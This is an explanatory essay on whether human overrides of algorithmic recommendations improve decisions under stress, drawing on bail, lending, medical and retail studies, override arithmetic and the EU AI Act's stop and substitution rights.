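# Do human overrides of algorithmic decisions improve outcomes under stress?

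## What an override is, and when it should improve a decision

Courts, hospitals, banks and planning departments now make many routine decisions with the help of an algorithm, a fixed procedure that turns the recorded facts of a case into a score, a forecast or a recommended action. An American judge deciding whether to jail a defendant before trial often has a risk score. Ordering software warns a doctor that two drugs may interact. A lender's model approves or refuses a loan, and a supply planner begins the month with a computed sales forecast. In most such settings, a person makes the final decision. The hope is that people will catch what the software misses, especially in an emergency, when conditions are unusual and mistakes have serious consequences. Researchers have argued since the 1920s about whether people do so under ordinary conditions.

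An *override* is a human decision that departs from what an algorithm recommended or was about to do. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) formalizes this in a study of bail judges in a large American city. The algorithm turns the recorded facts X into a risk score a(X) and recommends release when the score is at or below a threshold s. The judge sees the score, the recommendation, the same facts and some information the algorithm does not use. She forms her own estimate of the risk and releases the defendant when that estimate is at or below her own threshold. She overrides the algorithm whenever her decision differs from its recommendation.

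A judge may override an algorithm because she ranks the defendants' risk differently, or because she accepts its ranking but wants to release more or fewer people. Only the first kind of disagreement tests how well she predicts risk.

### Stopping and substituting

A *stop right* is the right to halt or block an action without choosing another in its place. For example, a bystander can press an escalator's red button when a child's shoe catches in the steps, without knowing how the escalator should run. A *substitution right* is the right to replace the algorithm's decision with one's own. A driver uses it when she takes the coast road instead of the motorway her navigation app recommended.

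A person needs to know more to substitute a good decision than to stop a bad one. The bystander who stops an escalator needs to know only that continuing is worse than halting, while the driver who rejects a route has to know a better one. This difference disappears in a yes-or-no decision, since blocking a release means detaining the person, but it grows with the number of options. Stopping also requires a harmless state to stop in, which an escalator has but an aircraft in mid-air does not.

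The European Union's AI Act has separate clauses for the right to substitute a decision and the right to stop the system. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output, which is a substitution right. They must also have a stop button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt "in a safe state". According to the law firm VdA, these duties apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to systems built into products from 2 August 2028. AI safety researchers use the off-switch model to study whether a machine would have reason to accept a stop command, which is a separate question from whether people use the button well.

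### Three kinds of stress

"Under stress" can describe the person, the world or the machine, and a good deal of confusion comes from running these together.

*Pressure on the person* is stress as the decision-maker feels it, such as little time, a heavy workload, fear or a recent shocking event. In an example from Angelova and colleagues, some judges had just heard a case in which a defendant on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence. The less accurate judges then became much more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants, although the event provided almost no information about those defendants. These judges' accuracy did not detectably improve.

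Pressure can lead people to override an algorithm more often or less often. It can increase *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. It can also increase *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough checking, which Article 14 requires overseers to bear in mind. A frightened planner may reject a forecast that an exhausted one would accept unchecked. Both tendencies make people worse at judging when to override.

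*Change in the world* is a shift that makes an algorithm's training data a poor guide to the present. *Integration of Statistical Methods and Judgment for Time Series Forecasting* (Armstrong and Collopy, 1998), a review of 47 empirical studies, names new laws, wars and new products as breaks that can make past data irrelevant. Slower drift also makes predictions worse. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) notes that technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems to keep them current, while medical risk scores may stay unchanged for decades although they lose their value within years.

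The remaining kind is a *fault in the algorithm*, such as wrong inputs, a software error, or a failed sensor. Conditions may be ordinary and the person calm, but the fault can be hard to notice because the system's output can still look normal.

Overrides deserve less trust than usual when pressure impairs a person's judgment, and more when changed conditions or a fault make the algorithm less accurate. Emergencies tend to combine these problems. In the first weeks of a pandemic, a loan officer is anxious and overworked, and the credit model was trained on data from years without a lockdown. Whether her overrides help depends on whether her judgment or the model's accuracy has declined more, which can't be determined just from knowing that the situation is stressful.

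### Why the override rate says nothing about value

How often people override an algorithm is the easiest thing to measure, but it is nearly useless on its own for judging whether overrides improve decisions. Suppose 100 of an algorithm's 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and a person overrides 150 of the 1,000. If those 150 include every wrong one, she corrects 100 errors and makes 50 new ones, leaving 50 fewer errors overall. If they include none of the wrong ones, she makes 150 new errors and corrects nothing. Her override rate is 15% in both cases and in every case between them.

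Override rates are often high in practice. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, studied a Wisconsin judge who went against the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial risk tool, in slightly more than 30% of cases. That rate alone doesn't show whether the judge was exercising healthy independence or being stubborn. In the data of Angelova and colleagues, judges who outperformed the algorithm and judges who fell short of it overrode at similar rates, at similar risk scores, for defendants who looked alike on paper. A high rate can still go together with bad results in a particular workplace. Angelova and colleagues cite a study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, who found that hiring managers with high override rates ended up with worse hires, but they had to look at how the hires turned out to learn this.

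To judge whether an override improved a decision, we need to know what would have happened if the person had followed the algorithm. For many decisions no record can show this, because the decision determines which outcomes are seen. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg, Leskovec and colleagues, 2017) named this difficulty *selective labels*. For example, outcomes may be seen only for defendants who were released.

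Suppose a risk tool recommends release for two defendants. The judge follows the recommendation for one, who misses her court date, and the court records a failure. The judge overrides it for the other and keeps him in jail. Guards bring him to court, so nobody learns whether he would have come by himself. If he would have, the override was a mistake that doesn't appear in the records. Lenient overrides are easier to check, because when a judge frees someone the tool would have detained, a later arrest goes on file. Court data therefore show a judge's errors of leniency but not errors of severity, and a comparison with the algorithm that ignores this gap will be biased.

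*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) finds this problem outside courts too, wherever earlier decisions screen people in or out. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes encountering it as a graduate student while advising a company that made very small loans. When a loan officer had approved a loan that the model would have refused, the repayment record showed who was right. There was no such record when the officer had refused a loan that the model would have approved, because the loan was never made.

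Suppose the officer refused 100 applicants whom the model would have approved. Her refusals prevented 100 errors if all of them would have defaulted, and caused 100 if all would have repaid. If both kinds of error are equally costly, the value of her overrides lies somewhere between −100 and +100, and the repayment data cannot narrow that range. In D'Amour's general form, the width of the range is (1 + ℓ) times the share of such cases, where ℓ is the cost of refusing a good borrower relative to that of approving a bad one.

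For bail, the range of possible results can be too wide to answer the question. When Angelova and colleagues filled in the missing outcomes first with the best case and then with the worst, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranged from 0% to 98%. They got a usable answer by relying on the near-random assignment of cases to judges. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) points out that any method of filling in the missing outcomes relies on assumptions that the data cannot confirm.

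### Meehl's finding and the broken leg

The theory begins by comparing people with formulas, without considering overrides. Recht describes how the sociologist Ernest Burgess worked with the Illinois parole board in the 1920s to predict which prisoners would reoffend after release. Burgess listed 21 factors, such as age, type of offence and whether the man had ever held a job, scored each as 0 or 1, and added them up. Of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors, one reoffended, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

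He then compared his sum with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists on 1,000 men. The psychiatrists were correct for 85% and 80% of the men they thought safe, compared with 86% for the sum. They were correct for 30% and 51% of the men they expected to fail, compared with 51% for the sum. The psychiatrists could answer "uncertain", which the sum did not allow.

In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl collected comparisons of expert judgement with statistical rules. He used "clinical" for any informal judgement made in an expert's head and "statistical" for a rule based on past frequencies. According to passages in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, he counted 16 to 20 comparisons, depending on how strictly they were screened, and the clinicians did better in at most one. Later reviews have found much the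 same. Recht reports that Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 predictions in 2000 and found the mechanical method clearly better in 46%, the two methods within about five percentage points of each other in 48%, and the clinicians clearly better in under 6%. Ægisdóttir and colleagues reviewed 48 predictions in 2006 and found the clinicians better in 10%.

Recht argues that this outcome is nearly guaranteed by the rules of the contest. Meehl compared the two sides on questions with a short list of possible answers, gave both the same facts, and judged them by their average score. Now sort all the cases into groups with identical recorded facts, and let q be the share of a group in which the event occurs. If everyone in the group receives the same prediction p, and S(p, y) is the penalty for predicting p when the outcome is y, the group's average penalty is

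q·S(p, 1) + (1 − q)·S(p, 0).

In that expression, the best prediction depends only on the penalty and on q, which is a frequency that a statistical rule can estimate. If 100 prisoners have identical files and 30 of them will reoffend, a rule that predicts "safe" for all of them is right 70 times. A psychiatrist who has only the same files and picks out 20 of the men as dangerous can expect to be right on six of those 20, while the rule would be right on 14.

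The argument assumes that the future will resemble the past and that the human has no facts the formula lacks. Either assumption can fail. Meehl himself gave the famous counterexample to the second. A table of past behaviour gives a 90% chance that a Professor Glotz will go to the cinema on a Friday, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Broken legs are too rare to have been included as a variable in the data, so anybody who knows about this one will be right to ignore the table and put the chance near zero.

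The broken leg is the standard example of *private information*, meaning relevant facts that the human has and the algorithm lacks. Lenders call the unquantified kind *soft information*, such as an impression of how well a shopkeeper runs the shop. Angelova and colleagues use "private information" more broadly, for all the information a judge has that the algorithm does not use. They point out that some of it is noise, such as whether the local football team won that week.

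Meehl accepted the broken leg example but did not think it settled the question, because people who believe they have spotted a broken leg may be wrong, and they may spot them far too often. He proposed recording each time a clinician declared a case to be different and counting how often the clinician was right. If that record was worse than the table's, he would ignore the clinician. The book ends, "Always the actuary will have the final word." Recht objects that this final word covers only averages over outcomes somebody chose to count, and that the person affected by a decision may reasonably care about other things. That objection is fair, but Meehl's count is still the right test of the narrower question of whether overrides reduce errors, and a little arithmetic makes it exact.

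### When overriding pays

Suppose an algorithm makes N yes-or-no decisions, where a wrong yes is as harmful as a wrong no, and gets a share e of them wrong. The *correct-override rate*, h, is the share of the algorithm's wrong decisions that the human overrides. The *mistaken-override rate*, f, is the share of its right decisions that the human overrides.

With only two options, reversing a wrong decision always produces the right one, and reversing a right decision always produces an error. There are N·e wrong decisions, of which the person corrects N·e·h. There are N·(1 − e) right ones, of which she spoils N·(1 − e)·f. The net gain is therefore

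N[e·h − (1 − e)·f],

and it is positive only if

h/f > (1 − e)/e.

If an algorithm errs in 10% of cases, a person's overrides improve decisions overall only if the person is more than nine times as likely to override a wrong decision as a right one. That ratio must exceed 99 at an error rate of 1%, and about 2.3 at 30%. At any error rate, more than half of all overrides must reverse a wrong decision. Someone who overrides at random is equally likely to override right and wrong decisions, and so does harm whenever the algorithm is right more than half the time.

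The two rates also tend to move together. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) explains why. When the evidence is ambiguous, anyone who requires less of it to say "yes" catches more true cases but also raises more false alarms. In the paper's illustration, a strict threshold for suspecting breast cancer catches 80% of cancers and wrongly flags 20% of healthy women, while a lenient one catches 95% and flags 50%. If two people identified an algorithm's errors at these same rates, h/f would be 4 for the strict person and 1.9 for the lenient one. The strict person's overrides would improve results once the algorithm's error rate passed 20%, and the lenient person's only once it passed about 34%. Urging people to "use their judgement more" can therefore make results worse even though they catch more errors.

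Here is the condition at work on 1,000 cases:

| Situation | e | h | f | Errors corrected | Errors made | Net gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calm | 10% | 60% | 10% | 60 | 90 | −30 |
| Pressure on the person alone | 10% | 50% | 20% | 50 | 180 | −130 |
| Pressure together with a change in the world | 30% | 50% | 20% | 150 | 140 | +10 |

These figures are made up, and real ones have to come from experiments, from the records of courts, hospitals and lenders, and from accident reports. But the pattern is useful to know before looking at real data. When calm, the person is fairly good at telling the algorithm's right decisions from its wrong ones, yet her overrides still do slight harm because there are so many right decisions she can mistakenly reverse. Pressure makes her worse at telling them apart, and the loss grows. When conditions change and the algorithm's errors triple,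 her overrides become slightly helpful even though she is still under pressure. If she had stayed calm through the change, the net gain would have been 110.

Overriding improves decisions on balance when the algorithm's error rate is above f/(h + f). This threshold is about 14% for the calm person and about 29% for the person under pressure. The change in the world has raised the algorithm's error rate to just above the higher threshold.

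Outcomes can also be poor despite a gain of 10, because the gain only compares the person's decisions with the algorithm's in the same bad conditions. Together, the person and the algorithm make 290 errors in the changed world, compared with 130 in calm conditions.

The example's most doubtful step is holding h and f fixed while the world changes. A shift that misleads the model may also mislead the expert; Recht remarks that when outcomes become completely unlike past experience, clinician and actuary are both stuck. Armstrong and Collopy are more hopeful about experts who know of a large recent change that the data don't yet reflect, have no stake in the answer and have had good feedback on their earlier forecasts. They also warn that biased or unstructured revisions reduce accuracy. h can also get worse over the years, since people who mostly defer to a system may lose the expertise they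 need to correct it.

Unlike a yes-or-no decision, a forecast can be changed in the right direction but by too much. Armstrong and Collopy cite a study of ticket forecasts for arts performances in which experts adjusted the number in the right direction for 12 of 15 shows, but by so much that accuracy did not improve on average.

Costs are seldom equal. Let B be the benefit of correcting a wrong decision and C the cost of spoiling a right one. The net gain becomes N[e·h·B − (1 − e)·f·C], and overriding pays only if

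h/f > (1 − e)·C / (e·B).

If B is twice C, the calm person's result in the table changes from a loss of 30 to a gain of 30, even though her skill is the same. B and C also swap when the override goes the other way. A judge who changes a release to a detention may prevent a crime but risks jailing someone harmless, and the benefit and risk are reversed when a judge changes a detention to a release. Each direction therefore needs its own calculation, with its own e, h and f. The two kinds of error may also harm different people. In D'Amour's lending case, a bad loan hurts the lender, while a wrongful refusal mostly hurts the applicant.

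If overrides help only because one kind of mistake is much worse than the other, changing the tool's threshold is often simpler. Swets and colleagues show that the best threshold depends on how common the condition is and on the harms and benefits of each outcome. When a hospital's tool misses too many dangerous cases, the hospital can lower the threshold for all patients, which is more consistent than relying on individual doctors to override the tool when they feel uneasy. Overrides are justified when the person knows something about the individual case that the tool does not.

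Treating all errors as equally harmful is most misleading for warnings. When most warnings are unimportant, people increasingly dismiss them, a habit called *alert fatigue*. If a doctor dismisses 1,000 alerts and 900 of them are pointless, she is right 900 times and wrong 100 times. That is a net gain of 800 if missing a real warning is only as harmful as a pointless interruption, but a net loss if it is more than nine times as harmful.

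## Laboratory experiments on time pressure, workload and trust

An experimenter knows the right answer to every case and can decide in advance when the algorithm's advice will be wrong. This avoids selective labels and lets the experimenter count both kinds of mistaken response. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines *over-reliance* as accepting incorrect advice and *under-reliance* as rejecting correct advice. Over-reliance is therefore 1 − h, the share of wrong advice that the person fails to override, and under-reliance is f, the share of correct advice that the person overrides. Many experimenters count only over-reliance, but the value of overriding depends on both.

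### Advice against the clock

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) asked paid online participants to prescribe medicines to sick aliens. The screen showed all the information they needed, including each alien's symptoms and its own set of if-then rules, and they had to work out which of five medicines used the most symptoms. An AI assistant recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a correct but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. A correct but inferior medicine earned half a point, so the AI alone scored 70%.

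One group saw the recommendation together with the puzzle. A second group answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answers. A third group got a random mix of these two formats and puzzles with no recommendation, and a fourth group never got a recommendation. Two timers created the pressure. One covered the whole session, and the other counted down a "recommended" 60 seconds per alien, turned red at zero and continued into negative numbers, though running over had no consequences.

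In a first experiment, 159 people worked in five-minute shifts that alternated between timers and no timers. When the advice appeared with the puzzle, they copied bad advice 51% of the time without timers and 56% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After a timed shift, people seemed to keep hurrying even without a timer, which made the two conditions harder to compare. Swaroop and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which 316 new people each worked a single 20-minute session, either with timers throughout or with none.

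| When the advice appeared | Score, no timers → timers | Seconds per puzzle | Copied wrong or inferior advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 66% → 51% | 86 → 44 | – |
| With the puzzle | 77% → 74% | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| After a first answer | 79% → 76% | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |
| Random mix | 73% → 73% | 76 → 54 | 50% → 44% |

When the advice came with the puzzle, the timers cut the share of bad advice that people rejected from 59% to 41%. Their score fell by only 3 points, however, while people without help lost 15. The net value of their overrides, which is their score minus the AI's 70%, fell from about +7 points to about +4. With standard errors of one or two points on each score, that decline may be noise. Overriding still helped a little under pressure, in a task where the AI gave suboptimal advice 40% of the time.

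Participants also varied around the average. The half who copied bad advice least did better than the AI working alone, with and without timers, and the other half mostly did not. This difference is partly built into the comparison, because copying bad advice lowers the score. But behaviour in the first ten minutes predicted who would copy bad advice in the last ten, so the habit was fairly stable, at least within a session.

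Professionals working in their own field also relied more on AI when hurried, though the increase was smaller. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology staff, most with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. They judged 20 images without AI and then, at least two weeks later, the same 20 with an AI's estimate beside them. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

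Psychologists measure this kind of influence with the *weight of advice*,

w = (F − I)/(A − I),

where I is the person's initial estimate, A the advice and F the final answer. A pathologist who first says 20%, sees the AI say 40% and settles on 30% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. In a statistical model of the final answers, the AI's weight rose from 0.41 without the countdown to 0.48 with it, and the weight of the pathologist's own estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

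With AI advice, the typical error in the estimates fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But pathologists often use the estimate to decide whether a sample is suitable for direct DNA sequencing, which requires at least 25% tumour cells. Of 560 answers to that question, 29 changed from wrong to right after contrary AI advice and 38 changed from right to wrong. The harmful changes were equally common with and without the countdown, at 19 each, but the estimates behind them were further from the truth with it (27.8 points) than without it (19.4 points). Some of these changes would probably have happened without the AI, because a person who judges the same image twice may land on different sides of the threshold. No group repeated the task without AI advice, so the number is unknown.

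The AI in Rosbach's experiment was trained on one collection of breast-cancer images, but some of the study's images came from other collections. It made large errors on about half of the study's images. The pathologists gave its estimates less weight when they were poor, but never managed to disregard them.

### Whatever came first

Earlier experiments disagree on whether time pressure makes people depend more on automation. Rosbach and colleagues cite one in which it increased dependence and another in which it reduced it. Much of the disagreement may be due to when people see the AI's advice. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares two studies that differed in this way. Rastogi and colleagues showed an AI prediction at the start of the task, and people with less time were worse at moving away from it when it was wrong. Cao and colleagues showed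 the recommendation after people had made up their minds, and those with less time were more likely to keep their first answer.

In both cases hurried people stuck with whichever came first, the advice or their own answer. If that is right, time pressure lowers both h and f when the advice comes first and raises both when the person's own answer comes first. Swaroop's results do not fit this perfectly, because participants also copied slightly more bad advice under pressure when they had answered first.

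Mastrianni and colleagues' own experiment shows that sticking to a first answer can do harm. They gave 35 surgeons, emergency physicians and other trauma clinicians twelve simulated cases of injured children, with limited time to decide whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In some cases, a display recommended an answer after the spoken case report ended. The experimenters made the recommendation right in 306 decisions and wrong in 102. In about a third of these 408 decisions, the clinician answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared.

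In the remaining decisions, excluding three in which time ran out, clinicians overrode 69 of 201 correct recommendations (f = 34%) and 36 of 70 incorrect ones (h = 51%). The ratio h/f was therefore 1.5. Because about a quarter of the recommendations were wrong, the ratio would have had to be nearly 3 for the overrides to increase the number of correct decisions. The clinicians got 168 of the 271 decisions right, and would have got 201 right by always following the display.

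Few of those 69 mistakes were deliberate rejections of the advice. In 66 decisions, a clinician had already chosen a wrong answer when a correct recommendation appeared, and in only 15 of them did the clinician switch to the right one. Clinicians also changed only two of the 31 right answers they had already chosen when a wrong recommendation appeared. Their odds of a correct decision were still 1.8 times as high with the recommendations and an information display as with no support. Every case was timed, though, so the experiment can't show whether the same clinicians would have reconsidered more often with more time.

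### Queues, stakes and longer deadlines

At work, time pressure comes more often from a queue than from a countdown. In *Algorithm Reliance*, Snyder, Keppler and Leider (2026) had participants recommend jokes to simulated customers. For each customer, participants saw ratings of four jokes and picked one of eight others. They could press a button to get an algorithm's choice. They earned money for well-liked jokes and for speed, and the time customers spent waiting in line counted against them. In the busy condition, customers arrived every eight seconds on average.

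People were more willing to take the algorithm's advice when the queue was busier or the algorithm was better. Compared with people who had no algorithm, those with the better one recommended better jokes and those with the inferior one recommended slightly worse jokes. Surprisingly, taking the algorithm's advice did not reliably save time. People served customers faster than the no-algorithm group only when the algorithm was good and the queue was busy, although working faster would have earned them more in every condition. In the other conditions, they apparently used the time they could have saved to consider whether to trust the algorithm.

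In the working paper *Algorithm Reliance Under Pressure*, Snyder, Keppler and Leider (2022) report that the effect of load on reliance grew over time, because a busier queue gave people more experience with the algorithm and more feedback about it. Some of what looks like an effect of pressure may therefore be people learning to rely on the algorithm, which is sensible if the algorithm is good.

Fewer experiments have tested longer deadlines. *Offloading Score* (2026) describes one in which people had either one hour or four to build web applications with any AI tools they liked. The experiment tested a new measure of reliance on AI, on the assumption that a valid measure would be higher for the one-hour group. That assumption is somewhat doubtful, given the mixed results above.

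*Raising the Stakes* (2025) reports no significant difference between high-stakes and low-stakes participants in how well they separated good advice from bad. If anything, the high-stakes group followed wrong advice more often. People who took longer over a decision rejected more of the wrong advice (h) but also more of the right advice (f), which is a familiar pattern. This is only a correlation, since nobody assigned the longer thinking times.

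### Aversion and automation bias

The experiments that made algorithm aversion famous involved no time pressure. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to make forecasts, such as how well MBA students would do, based on their applications. Participants could then tie their pay to a statistical model's forecasts or to a human's. Those who had first seen the model make forecasts, including mistaken ones, forgave its errors less readily than a person's and were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the human.

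This matters in emergencies because shocks cause algorithms to make visible errors. A planner who has just seen her forecasting software make a large error has had the same experience that made Dietvorst's participants reluctant to use an algorithm. Whether her distrust is a mistake depends on whether the software will keep making such errors.

Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) argued that aversion to algorithms should be strongest where outcomes are hard to predict, because people feel the difference between a perfect forecast and a near miss much more keenly than the difference between a bad miss and a slightly worse one. For example, a model that is always off by 10 has a smaller average error than a hunch that is exactly right half the time and off by 30 otherwise, which averages 15. But if the pain of an error grows only with its square root, the average pain is about 3.2 for the model and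 2.7 for the hunch, so the hunch feels better. When outcomes are less predictable, a good model is less likely to be nearly perfect, and people are more tempted to gamble on their own judgement. On this account, people would override more after a shock even if they had no better information than before.

The classic experiments on automation bias came from aviation research. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flight task with instruments to monitor. Some had a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Students with the aid missed events it failed to announce (*omission errors*) and followed its recommendations even when other instruments, which they knew to be completely reliable, contradicted it (*commission errors*). Students without the aid did better at monitoring. Only commission errors are failures to override,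 because in an omission error the aid has made no recommendation.

Rosbach and colleagues cite two estimates from medicine. A review by Goddard and colleagues found that wrong advice overturned a right judgement in 6% to 11% of cases, and Lyell and Coiera calculated that erroneous decision support raises the likelihood of a wrong clinical judgement by 26%. The role of workload is less clear. Researchers have mostly linked automation bias to multitasking, but it also appears in people with a single task, perhaps because checking the machine's answer is itself hard work.

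A single habit could produce both algorithm aversion and automation bias. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) summarises work by Balakrishnan and colleagues, who found that people blend their own judgement with the algorithm's. They rely on the algorithm too much when their own insight is worth more, and too little when it is worth less. Someone who always gives advice a weight of about one half will seem too sceptical when the advice is excellent and too trusting when it is terrible.

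### How radiologists used AI predictions

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) ran the most careful test of this blending in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Each radiologist read some cases with the image alone, some with an AI's probabilities that an abnormality was present, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both. The AI was not given the history, so this was private information in the strict sense. Most of the conditions have no definitive test, so they used the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the right answer.

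The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's, but did not make them more accurate on average. Clinical history, which the AI lacked, reduced their average error by 4%, so the radiologists had a little useful information to add.

The average effect was zero because gains and losses cancelled out. AI predictions helped when the predicted probability of an abnormality was very low, or when the radiologist was unsure. They hurt when the predicted probability was intermediate, or when the radiologist had been confident, and usually right, that nothing was there. A perfectly rational radiologist would never do worse with the predictions, because they could ignore useless ones, so the losses must come from how radiologists combined the predictions with their own judgment.

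In Agarwal and colleagues' model, the losses come from two errors. Radiologists gave the AI's opinion too little weight (*automation neglect*), and they treated it as independent of their own although both came from the same X-ray. The second error can make a radiologist's decisions worse than they would be without AI, whereas the first alone could only waste some of the AI's benefit.

A made-up case shows how a correct AI estimate can mislead a radiologist. Suppose 10% of patients have a certain abnormality, which is odds of 1 to 9, and a faint shadow on the image multiplies the odds by six, to 6 to 9, or 40%. The radiologist sees the shadow and estimates 40%. The AI also reports 40%, based on the same shadow, so her estimate should not change. If she treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence, she multiplies by six again and gets 36 to 9, or 80%. If she also gives the AI's estimate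 half the weight it deserves, she multiplies by the square root of six instead and gets about 62%. Her two mistakes partly cancel, but her estimate is still too high.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless training can correct these errors, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction. They would send few cases to a radiologist with AI advice, the arrangement most override rules assume. The experiment had no time limit, so it didn't test whether radiologists would do worse when hurried.

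*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports an experiment in which the AI gave a qualitative recommendation instead of a precise probability. People again gave it too little weight, especially when they were more confident in their own view. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) reanalyzes the data on the 227 radiologists and finds that, among those of similar accuracy, the ones whose confidence better matched their accuracy gained more from the AI. This may help identify in advance who overrides well, but the evidence is tentative because an earlier analysis of the same data, which Agarwal and colleagues cite, found that radiologists' characteristics and baseline performance did not predict the effect of AI help.

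### When the combination beats the better partner

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, collected 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that tested people alone, the AI alone and the two together. These gave 370 effect sizes, expressed as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

People and algorithms together did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). On tasks that involved choosing between set options, as overriding does, the shortfall was 0.27. On creative tasks such as writing, there was a gain of 0.19 that could have been chance.

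The average matters less than whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination outperformed both, by 0.46, but when the AI did, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. In over 95% of these systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the loss of 0.54 comes mostly from leaving that decision to the less accurate of the two. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation of its advice made no significant difference.

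In one pair of experiments in the collection, for example, the AI was right 73% of the time in both. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. People classifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Compared with always following the AI, overriding it lost a net 4 correct answers per 100 on the hotel reviews and gained a net 17 on the birds. To gain 17, people must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors per 100 cases, so their h was at least 63%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

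If so, the case for letting people override weakens as algorithms improve, unless people have information the algorithm lacks. It would strengthen again if conditions changed and the algorithm began to perform worse than people, provided they had kept their own skill. These experiments rarely tested that. They also ended in mid-2023, and AI systems have improved greatly since. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that the pessimistic average reflects experiments that paid too little attention to human learning, which may well be true. In Snyder's joke experiment, though, busy people with a good algorithm learned over time to accept its advice more often and more quickly.

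### Mild stress and short exposure

Because these experiments assigned participants at random, they can show cause and effect more clearly than court or hospital records can. Swaroop's timed group copied more bad advice than the untimed group because of the timers. But a red timer is a poor imitation of an emergency, and nobody in these studies was frightened or had to answer to a patient's family. One surgical resident in the trauma experiment thought that in a real case "I may be more afraid to go against what the AI says", and other clinicians worried about the legal consequences of ignoring it. Real stakes may therefore push people towards following the AI for reasons that have little to do with accuracy.

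Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference by type of participant, so using untrained participants may be a smaller problem than it looks. In Rosbach's study, however, more experienced pathologists relied on the AI less.

Short exposure is a more serious limitation. Swaroop's participants used their AI for 20 minutes, while a doctor may work with the same system for years. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithm assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes with continued use. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) reports that radiologists' diagnoses and an AI's predictions converged after the AI was introduced to detect blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists may have learned how far to trust the AI, or they may have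 stopped checking it, and a single short session cannot show which will happen.

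## Field experiments that gave or withheld the right to override

In a field experiment, researchers randomly choose which people doing a real job may override the algorithm. Suppose a retailer acts on its managers' overrides in half of its shops, chosen at random, and ignores them in the other half. The two groups of shops are alike on average in everything else, so if their profits differ by more than chance would explain, the overrides caused the difference.

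These experiments compare the total results of the group that could override with those of the group that couldn't, so nobody has to work out which overrides were right. Selective labels also matter much less, because a good product wrongly removed or a good borrower wrongly refused shows up as lost profit. The comparison measures the net gain N[e·h·B − (1 − e)·f·C] directly, in money or in injuries. It doesn't measure h and f separately, so it can show that overrides lost money without showing whether people missed the algorithm's errors or spoiled its good decisions.

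What a field experiment measures depends on what the organisation randomises. If only some people get the right to override, it measures the value of overriding. If people always make the final decision but see the algorithm's advice for only some cases, it measures the value of the advice. If some cases go to a person and others to a machine, nobody overrides anything, so the experiment shows only which does better alone.

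### Spare parts: one loss and one gain

An American car parts retailer had a tool that flagged poorly selling products for removal from particular stores, using data including local car registrations, the weather and detailed product histories. The company's buyers rejected more than half of the tool's choices and kept those products on the shelves. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*, tested whether the buyers were right to do so. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?*, the company followed the buyers' overrides in some stores and ignored them in a random selection of others. The experiment lasted 12 months and covered more than 30,000 products.

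The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall, although they raised it by more than 23% for new products. The net effect was negative because most car parts are for established models, with steady or declining sales.

The buyers had a good source of private information about new parts. While a car is under warranty, its owner takes it to a dealership for repairs, and the dealership gets its parts from the original manufacturer. The manufacturer therefore sees early demand for a part that doesn't appear in the retailer's sales history. The researchers learned in interviews that buyers and suppliers regularly discussed such information.

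These buyers formally had a stop right, since they could block a removal. But blocking could do harm, because the product kept taking up shelf space that a better one could have used.

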